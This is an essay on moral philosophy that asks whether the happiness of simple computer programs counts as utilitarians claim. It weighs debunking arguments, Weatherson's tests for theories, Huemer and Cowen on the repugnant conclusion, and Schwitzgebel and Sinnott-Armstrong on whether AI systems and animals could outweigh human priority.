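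Singer suspects that no moral principle separates the cases. He cites Joshua Greene's brain scans, in which people considering acts like pushing the stranger showed more activity in areas associated with emotion than people considering acts like pulling the switch. The minority who approved of acts like pushing also took longer to answer. Our ancestors lived in small groups where violence meant hitting, pushing or strangling, so we inherited a strong reaction to pushing but not to switches. Singer thinks it doesn't matter morally whether a way of killing was possible a million years ago. He accepts that Greene's results were preliminary and that facts about the brain can't prove a moral conclusion by themselves.

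This is a debunking argument, which tries to show that a belief has a cause unrelated to its truth and so deserves less trust. One can make a similar argument about the happy computer. Singer thinks evolution explains much of our sense of duty to relatives and to those who return favours. A program is not a relative and does not return favours, so we would probably feel little for it even if its happiness mattered as much as ours. If this explanation raises the probability of the reaction, given that utilitarianism is true, from 0.3 to 0.8, the reader's confidence in utilitarianism falls to 47% instead of 25%. The argument gives her no reason to become more confident in utilitarianism than she was at the start.

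Singer (2005), in *Intuitions, heuristics, and utilitarianism*, also argues that the role of heuristics in moral judgement undermines the objection from intuition. Heuristics are simple rules that usually work well. "Don't let people go cold to keep a machine running" has been an excellent rule in nearly every real situation. A person who has absorbed it may still feel that it applies in the stipulated version, which removes most of the reasons for following it.

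Some philosophers doubt that such explanations justify ignoring our judgements about cases altogether. *Intuitions, Experiments, and Armchairs* (2014) rejects three common arguments for doing so, which appeal to disagreement, framing effects, and debunking explanations.

Debunking may also threaten the intuitions on which utilitarianism rests. Singer replies that our evolutionary past doesn't seem to explain the judgement that five deaths are worse than one, since evolution gave us no general love of mankind. He compares this judgement to the utilitarian Henry Sidgwick's axiom that, from the point of view of the universe, one individual's good matters no more than another's. He suggests that such judgements are rational intuitions, but admits that it is hard even to specify what this means.

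Belief in impartiality has a religious history too. Singer says that we may find it hard to shake off intuitions about abortion and euthanasia because Christianity dominated our society for nearly 2,000 years. But Christians also taught people to love their neighbours as themselves. If a religious origin discredits the intuitions about abortion and euthanasia, it seems to discredit impartiality as well.

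Sidgwick's axiom also leaves open what an individual's good is. It supports line 1 of the objection, but a hedonist needs the further claim that pleasure is all that makes a life go well. Evolution can easily explain why we think pleasure is good, because animals that enjoyed food and sex left more offspring. A hedonist could answer that she knows her own pleasure is good by feeling it. That is plausible, but it doesn't show that nothing else is good for her. The debunking argument therefore works better against readers who put the tenant first than against those who think a life of nothing but bliss is empty.

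Singer rejects reflective equilibrium as a test of moral theories. He argues that a scientific theory has to explain observations, but a moral theory tells us what to do, and the best one might conflict with all our ordinary judgements. Norman Daniels defends a "wide" version of the method that also takes account of reasons for distrusting our judgements. Singer doesn't object to a version wide enough to let us reject all our ordinary judgements, but he considers it close to vacuous. That seems too harsh, because even the wide version requires a reason for giving up each judgement.

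### When a theory may overrule a judgement

Weatherson (2003), in *What Good are Counterexamples?*, observes that philosophers rarely treat counterexamples to utilitarianism as fatal, although most think that Gettier cases refute the theory that knowledge is justified true belief. In one Gettier case, a man looks at a clock that has always worked and sees that it shows three. It is three, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours ago. His belief is true and justified, yet he doesn't seem to *know* the time. Weatherson thinks the philosophers who study knowledge are usually the ones who treat counterexamples wrongly.

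He proposes four tests for a philosophical theory:

- It conflicts with as few intuitions as possible, especially strong ones.
- It has no unacceptable theoretical consequences, such as making the best decision depend on how somebody describes the options.
- It explains an important concept in terms of other important concepts.
- It is simple.

A theory can do badly on the first test and still be the best overall, although Weatherson would reject one that conflicted with nearly all our intuitions. Counterexamples do less damage if they are far-fetched, or if we can explain why people make the mistake. Both conditions help the utilitarian here. She can also point out that "equal welfare counts equally, except in a computer" is more complicated than her own principle. Weatherson says it would be good news for utilitarianism if it had no plausible, reasonably systematic rival.

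His argument for simplicity is more convincing for knowledge than for ethics. He thinks words are more useful when they pick out natural categories, which is why we no longer count whales as fish. This may justify using the word "know" in a simpler way. It is less obvious that our obligations to one another must be simple, since complicated relationships can make moral rules complicated.

We also can't test moral intuition independently. Weatherson cites Robert Cummins's comparison with Galileo's telescope, which people could check by pointing it at distant mountains on Earth and then going to look at them. We have no similar check for intuitions. Ernest Sosa replies that we can't check perception as a whole either. But as Weatherson points out, we can at least check sight against touch, and it is hard to see how one kind of intuition could check another. This problem affects Sidgwick's axiom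 as much as the critic's judgement about the tenant.

### Cases outside our experience

Our moral intuitions might be fairly reliable about the people and animals we live with but not about a trillion happy programs, just as a bathroom scale may be accurate for people and useless for lorries. This objection is different from the complaint that the case is impossible. *Must Hypothetical Counterexamples Be Possible?* argues that there is no theoretical reason to require possible cases, and an impossible case can be easy to judge. For example, we can tell that it would be wrong to torture a talking tree.

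However, ignoring our judgements about programs also costs the utilitarian something. Compare two principles:

- Equal welfare counts equally wherever it occurs.
- Equal welfare counts equally in people and animals, but not at all in programs.

The two principles agree in every case that doesn't involve programs, so our judgements about ordinary cases can't favour one over the other, however reliable those judgements are. If we also ignore our judgements about programs, the utilitarian has to rely on the first principle's simplicity, or on the argument that what a mind is made of doesn't matter in itself.

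The case may also become less hypothetical. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong note that conscious robots were a fantasy in the 1970s, but many serious AI researchers now think they are coming soon. If people lived alongside happy programs for generations and still saw no value in their happiness, that would be much stronger evidence against utilitarianism than a reaction to a story. Today's reaction would seem more likely to come from unfamiliarity if those people came to value the programs' happiness.

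### What the repugnant conclusion teaches

The world of slightly happy programs is a version of Parfit's repugnant conclusion, which some philosophers accept. *In defence of repugnance* (Huemer 2008) claims that four lines of argument lead to this conclusion, while opponents rely on a bare intuition, which several distorting factors may have influenced. Huemer also thinks that theories designed to avoid the conclusion have even more counterintuitive results. He therefore considers the intuition against it one of the best candidates for revision.

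Huemer (2008), in *Revisionary intuitionism*, argues more generally that abstract, formal intuitions are often the least vulnerable to sceptical doubts, so we should usually prefer them to intuitions about concrete situations. This favours the abstract judgement that "better than" is transitive over our horror at the concrete case of replacing ten billion people with slightly happy programs.

But Huemer is not a utilitarian. In the passages that Bentham's Bulldog quotes, Huemer denies that utilitarian intuitions are clearly more abstract than rival ones, since the claim that individuals have rights is also abstract.

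In 2021, Zuber and others published a joint statement that an adequate theory need not avoid the repugnant conclusion. This is a weaker claim than Huemer's, because the conclusion could still count against a theory without refuting it.

Cowen (1996), in *What Do We Learn from the Repugnant Conclusion?*, argues that the trouble extends well beyond population. He considers theories that rank outcomes by weighing different values against each other, and proves that none can meet four conditions:

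1. It can rank all outcomes.
2. More total happiness makes an outcome better in at least one respect.
3. No single value can outweigh all the others, however much of it there is.
4. A large enough increase in a value never becomes almost worthless.

The third and fourth conditions conflict. Suppose the culture and friendships of the human world are worth 1,000 points. If happiness can add points without limit, enough slightly happy programs will outweigh everything else, which breaks the third condition. To prevent this, we could let a total happiness of T units add only 1,000 × T/(T + 1,000) points, which never reaches 1,000. But then 99,000 units add 990 points, and a trillion more add less than 10. Those extra units can't make up for a small loss of culture worth 10 points, which breaks the fourth condition.

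Cowen finds the fourth condition the easiest to give up, but doubts that doing so solves the problem, because similar puzzles arise without any new beings. In one, a windfall could either give twenty million people fantastically happy lives or make everyone's chair slightly more comfortable. With enough people, the chairs produce more total happiness. Another involves only one person, who can have either two hundred years of ecstatic and profound life or aeons of muzak and potatoes. Anyone who objects to adding up the programs' tiny pleasures will probably object to these results too, so the objection isn't specific to computers.

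Cowen concludes that counterexamples are not decisive, and that we should compare theories by how bad their worst results are. If every theory of this kind has some absurd result, we should expect the true one to have some too, so finding one in utilitarianism doesn't make it less likely to be true. The critic has to show that utilitarianism's results are worse than its rivals'. Cowen also doubts that we can establish a moral view by eliminating the alternatives, so a utilitarian can't establish utilitarianism just by listing the absurd results of other theories.

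### Human priority or the principle

Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong discuss the same choice in their review of three books: Birch's *The Edge of Sentience*, Sebo's *The Moral Circle* and *Animals, Robots, Gods* by the anthropologist Webb Keane. They think all three writers come close to a radical conclusion and then retreat to moderate advice. They argue that if certain widely held moral principles are correct, then, given recent work on animals and computers, humans deserve far less priority than we usually give them.

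One such principle is that we owe beings concern in proportion to their capacity for pleasure and pain. There are so many insects that, under this principle, we may owe them far more concern in total than we owe humans. Another principle, which appeals to many non-utilitarians, is that beings who can consciously deliberate about what to do at least as well as humans deserve at least equal rights. If many AI systems soon have this ability and their interests oppose ours, humans could lose their priority under this principle too, even though it doesn't involve adding up pleasures.

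A third route starts from Sebo's book, which treats four claims as serious possibilities: that insects and AI systems matter morally, that every being that matters has an equal stake in life, that the value of lives adds up, and that equal interests count equally across species, materials and time. If all four are true, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong argue, we should apparently steer a runaway trolley into a human stranger to save two ants. They add that four claims can each be a serious possibility without their combination being one. For example, if each had an independent 50% chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be 6.25%. But someone who multiplied value by probability would still save seventeen ants over the stranger, since 17 × 0.0625 is slightly more than 1.

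Sebo thinks we might eventually have a duty to spend most of our resources on other beings. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong wish he had described a world in which we do so. One of their suggestions closely resembles the happy computer. In it, a moderate number of humans live modestly as maintenance workers on a planet covered with server farms. The servers have a 1% chance of containing a hundred trillion blissful AI minds, so the expected number is a trillion, more than a hundred times the present human population.

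They also question Sebo's mild advice for the near future. If the interests of fish and insects vastly outweigh ours, they write, telling people to put themselves first a little less often is like advising a murderous slave owner to beat his slaves slightly less.

Keane describes how different cultures treat animals, gods and machines, and suggests that people may come to treat AI systems as gods. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong reply that a practice can suit a whole culture and still be wrong, so we also need to ask whether the AI really feels anything. Keane's examples are still relevant to our reaction to the happy computer. If children raised to revere machines would find it absurd to *refuse* them electricity, our reaction may come largely from our upbringing.

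The conditional shows that some beliefs can't all be true, but not which to give up. Suppose a reader is 70% confident both that a principle is true and that the facts make it deny humans priority, and 90% confident that humans deserve priority. These can't both be right, so her two probabilities should add up to no more than 100%, which means cutting at least 60 points. She could lower her confidence in human priority, as a committed utilitarian would, or in the principle, as the critic would.

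In a September 2025 draft, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong took no stand on this choice. In the version published in the journal *Ethics* in April 2026, they say they are "of two minds". One of them is tempted to conclude that humanity doesn't deserve its usual priority, while the other is more inclined to replace or qualify any principle that implies this. They don't say who holds which view, but they agree that the issue needs more argument.

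### What rival theories imply about programs

Someone who gives up utilitarianism still needs a view about happy programs. Perfectionists might say that humans come first because we are more rational and sociable than other animals, with deeper emotions and a greater appreciation of beauty. But Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that future AI systems could exceed us in all these ways. We might then have a duty to create them and let them replace us. Both philosophers find it suspiciously convenient to assume that only humans have passed the one threshold that matters.

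A theory of rights protects the tenant's heating if the heating belongs to him, but it may also protect programs. Suppose a program can plan its future and has the same right to life as a person. A hospital needs the program's computer to save five patients and cannot copy the program first. If a surgeon may not kill one person to save five, the hospital may not delete the program. Many people would find that at least as strange as giving a happy program some electricity.

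The agents on the grid don't plan or deliberate, though, so they have no rights under a theory that bases rights on those abilities. A hedonistic utilitarian has to count them once the critic stipulates that they feel happy. Very simple happy programs are therefore a bigger problem for her theory than for rights theories and perfectionism, which have more trouble with sophisticated programs. The critic usually describes simple creatures and gives a number for their happiness, so the usual version of the case is harder for the hedonist to answer.

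Counting only biological humans and animals would protect the tenant in every version, but it would also mean that a perfect simulation of the tenant would have no claim to anything, and neither would we if we turned out to be simulated.

A more moderate view counts the happiness of programs, but gives it less weight than the same amount of human happiness. If program happiness counts for a hundredth as much, the thousand agents' gain of 200 units counts for only 2, and the tenant keeps his heating. With a hundred thousand agents, the gain of 20,000 units counts for 200, and he loses it again. An upper limit on the total weight of programs' happiness would protect him regardless of their number, but it would violate Cowen's fourth condition.
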